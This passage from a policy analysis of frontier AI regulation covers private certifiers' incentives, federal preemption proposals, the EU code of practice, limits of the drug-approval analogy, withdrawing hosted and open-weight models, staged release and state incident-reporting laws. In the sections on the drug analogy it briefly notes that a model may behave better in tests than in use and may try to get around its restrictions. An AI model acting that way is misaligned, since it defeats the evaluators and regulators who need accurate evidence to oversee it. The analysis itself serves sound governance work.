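How much the public gives up in such a deal depends on the harm. A certificate would weaken the threat of lawsuits where that threat is useful, which in Shavell's models means that victims sue and the company can pay. The public would lose less for disasters too costly for any developer to pay for, but such disasters are also the hardest for a certifier to test for.

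Private regulators may have little reason to look hard for problems. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled what happens when the government pays them a bounty for each violation they catch. Developers in the model can adjust to their regulator, cutting corners unless it has good detection tools. A regulator with good tools then catches nobody and earns nothing to cover their cost, so regulators stop buying the tools and developers go back to cutting corners.

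The paper recommends paying every private regulator except those that the government finds have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose good tools cost 2 units and the payment is 5. A careful regulator that buys the tools keeps 3 units, while a careless one that doesn't keeps all 5 unless the government discovers what it missed. Carelessness is therefore more profitable unless the government discovers at least 40% of the misses. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the government would still need its own people who can examine AI models, even though private regulators were attractive partly because the government would need fewer such people.

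### Relief from state law

In March 2025 OpenAI suggested a different trade in its advice to the White House on AI policy. Developers would voluntarily share their models with the federal government for testing, and in return the government would shield them from state AI laws. States were considering hundreds of AI bills at the time but had passed few laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so developers would mostly have gained protection from laws not yet passed.

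The states would give up more today, because California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws. OpenAI published a fuller plan in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Under the plan, Congress would copy much of those three laws into federal law and then stop states from regulating the same risks. A federal test before release would become compulsory, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would carry it out.

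CAISI could not block a model that did badly on the compulsory test, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The SANDBOX Act has a similar rule for agencies that do not answer in time. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. If each released a model every two months and each test took 30 days, CAISI would have to complete 30 tests a year, with two or three running at any time. That seems manageable for a well-staffed agency, but losing a few staff could make the test a formality.

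Khan's main concern is that developers would benefit as soon as Congress preempted state laws, while the public might wait years for the federal tests. There is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control or the progress of AI systems that improve themselves. Accelerated drug approval has the same weakness when a confirmatory trial runs late. Congress could reduce the problem by letting a state rule lapse only once the federal test that replaces it is running.

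In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a tougher version of the trade, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This version would also override state AI laws, but developers would owe a legal duty of care and the government could block unsafe models. Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would likewise let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

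Three other proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December.

- The FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, described in July as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for these models, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
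- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

A fast track would make the most sense under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, because that rule would create a check that the fast track could relax. Developers change their models often, so Congress would have to decide whether each new version of an approved model needed its own approval. Provisional permission could cover small updates while the regulator reviewed them, but someone would have to define which updates count as small.

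### The EU code of practice

The EU offers developers an easier way to prove that they comply with the AI Act. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns the Act's broad duties into specific steps on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs can show compliance by following the code, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. The Commission also promised some leniency in the first year to signatories trying in good faith to meet their commitments. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

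OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

Meta refused to sign the code and was not shut out of the European market, so signing is not mandatory in practice. So many other big developers signed probably partly because the code's requirements are modest. Most of them already published safety policies and tested their models for dangerous abilities.

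The code contains a very short fast track. A signatory must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report on a powerful model's risks by the time it releases the model. If it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later.

| Arrangement | What the developer gets | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework (2026) | Perhaps a lower risk of a federal order | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model |
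| Center for AI Policy bill (2024, proposed) | A two-page form instead of a full permit application | A system whose purpose looks harmless |
| SB 813 (2025 version, proposed) | A defence against some lawsuits | Certification by an approved private body |
| OpenAI's 2025 proposal | Relief from state law | Voluntary federal testing |
| OpenAI's 2026 proposal | Relief from state law | Compulsory federal testing without a veto, and yearly audits |
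| EU code of practice (in use) | Simpler proof of compliance | The code's steps on risk, transparency and copyright |

### How far the drug analogy holds

If governments did require approval before release, they could offer early release as a reward, as the FDA does. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in 2026 that the administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", like drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined the conditions such approval needs to work and found that frontier AI often does not meet them.

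Drug approval assumes a fixed product, so reports from thousands of patients all add to what the regulator knows about it. An AI model's developer, and often its customers, can change what the model does by training it a little more or connecting it to new tools. This makes it hard to decide when the model has become a new product, or whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. Change control plans like the FDA's would help with updates that the developer plans, but not with changes that others make.

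Regulators also need something to measure. Doctors know how to recognise liver damage and estimate its likelihood from a trial, but catastrophic AI risks have no such well-established indicators. Developers can pay experts to attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, but experts tend to test for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than it does in use.

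The problem is less severe for some abilities, such as hacking. A tester can check whether a model breaks into a practice computer network, and the NSA's classified test measures hacking ability. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable compulsory scheme would need such a benchmark, even though the executive order rules out a compulsory scheme.

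A benchmark score is at best a surrogate endpoint, however, and a confirmatory trial would be very hard to run. Regulators would need about 300 disaster-free years of use, added up across similar models, to be reasonably confident that a type of model had no more than a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. They would have to study warning signs instead, such as attacks that the developer stopped or attempts by a model to get around its restrictions, and it is uncertain whether those signs predict disasters.

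A third assumption is that most of the harm falls on the people who use the product. A patient can weigh a drug's risks with a doctor, but someone whose hospital is hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to the risk, and warnings and consent forms do not protect them. Limiting the number of users may not help much either, because one malicious user can do a lot of damage. Who the users are matters more, which is a good reason to start with customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

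Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect it, and a small number of large companies would be easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones. Cheaper training methods could weaken both advantages.

### Switching off a model

The last assumption is that the regulator can take a product off the market. This is easier for *hosted* models than for drugs. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers reach it over the internet, so the developer can cut everyone off at once, without the delay that kept Makena on sale. A developer can also restrict a model without removing it. When Fable came back, for example, it routed more requests to weaker models.

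A regulator that can act quickly can still make a bad decision. Londoño writes that the government justified the controls on Fable with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Businesses around the world rely on these models, so an unexpected shutdown can do considerable harm. A regulator could require evidence and allow a quick appeal while keeping the power to suspend a model in an emergency. The Center for American Progress similarly wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

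A model cannot be fully withdrawn once its weights are published, because anyone can copy the files, run them privately and train the model further to remove its safeguards. The developer can stop distributing the model, websites can delete it, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. These steps would reduce ordinary use but would not recover copies held by people who want to do harm. Thieves could create the same problem by stealing the weights of a hosted model, so a regulator that relies on withdrawal also has to consider the developer's security.

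The earlier worked example compared a fast track with full review under equally deep oversight. The fast track did at least as well as full review if bad products left the market within 13.7 months. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can remove it from use, whichever track it took, so a bad model does harm until people stop using it. If that takes two years, the fast track loses 7.2 units per model on average, even if the release itself does no irreversible damage.

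A regulator could let a developer offer a hosted version of a model for a few months before deciding whether the developer may publish the weights. Until the weights were published, researchers and small companies would be unable to study and adapt the model on their own computers, which they value. The regulator would also learn little from the hosted period about what the model could do without its safeguards, so testers would have to remove them and test the model separately.

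### Stages instead of a single gate

Opponents of drug-style approval argue that AI develops too fast for it. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a drug typically takes from discovery to registration with AI models that often last 10 to 15 months. The comparison exaggerates the delay, because research and trials take up most of a drug's years, and the FDA aims to complete a standard review in 10 months. But 10 months is still most of a model's life, and by the end of a three-year confirmatory study hardly anyone would still use the model. A 30-day check would take up about 8% of the life of a model that lasts a year.

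The same article says that approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand delays. The worry is reasonable, especially when only those companies have read the rules. Publishing the rules and exempting models far below the frontier would both help small developers.

Short product lives could also give a regulator more leverage. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies try to stay on good terms with the FDA because their future profits depend on getting their next drugs approved. An AI developer would need its next approval much sooner. If it had not delivered the promised evidence about its last model, the regulator could refuse to consider the next one. The FDA rarely has that much leverage over a company with a single profitable drug. The regulator would have this leverage only if the law gave it control over releases.

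Many supporters of approval now propose several checks. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, followed by monitoring. Checking before training makes sense because someone could steal or misuse a model before the company releases it. This is much less of a concern with an unapproved drug.

The White House framework adds later stages in which the government gets a model first, then trusted partners, then possibly everyone. Partners can use their early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before criminals have the same tool. GPT-5.6 spent only 12 days at the partner stage. That may be long enough to find obvious faults, but vetted partners are unlikely to use a model the way criminals would.

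Staging disadvantages everyone who has to wait. OpenAI complained that the delay kept useful tools from people defending computer networks. The Center for American Progress points out that a government choosing partners in secret could give one political party a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would make that harder, as would ending each stage on a fixed date unless the government gives a reason for extending it.

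Frequent outside evaluation could catch some of what a short stage misses, because it can continue as users find new ways to use a model. But evaluators need access, which governments can interfere with. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers while it made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

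Drug regulation began with powers over products already on sale. In 1906 Congress let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, and premarket review came three decades later. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules for AI could similarly teach regulators what to measure before they attempt full approval. They also warn that the worst harm might come before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

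### Duties that already apply after release

Three US states have passed laws that require some oversight of frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Developers do not get to release models sooner in return.

| Law | In force | Notable duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
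| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, unlike the SANDBOX Act's 72-hour deadline. However, a developer that does not look for incidents will have few to report. The law also covers only very serious events. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a criminal used a model to rob a small bank, the developer would probably not have to report it. Regulators would miss many of the smaller incidents that could warn them of a larger one.

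The penalties are small relative to developers' revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and its rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

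Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors check. Khan criticises the audits in OpenAI's federal plan because they would mainly test whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

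Some developers have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

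Evaluators in these positions can see problems that would never appear in an incident report, such as a test that the company stopped early or a warning that managers ignored. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Carpenter and Ezell report that the US government had over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and those examiners have legal powers. A developer that invites evaluators can decide not to renew the invitation, so evaluators who want to stay have a reason to be tactful. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote in September that the law should require independent monitors at every company (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).
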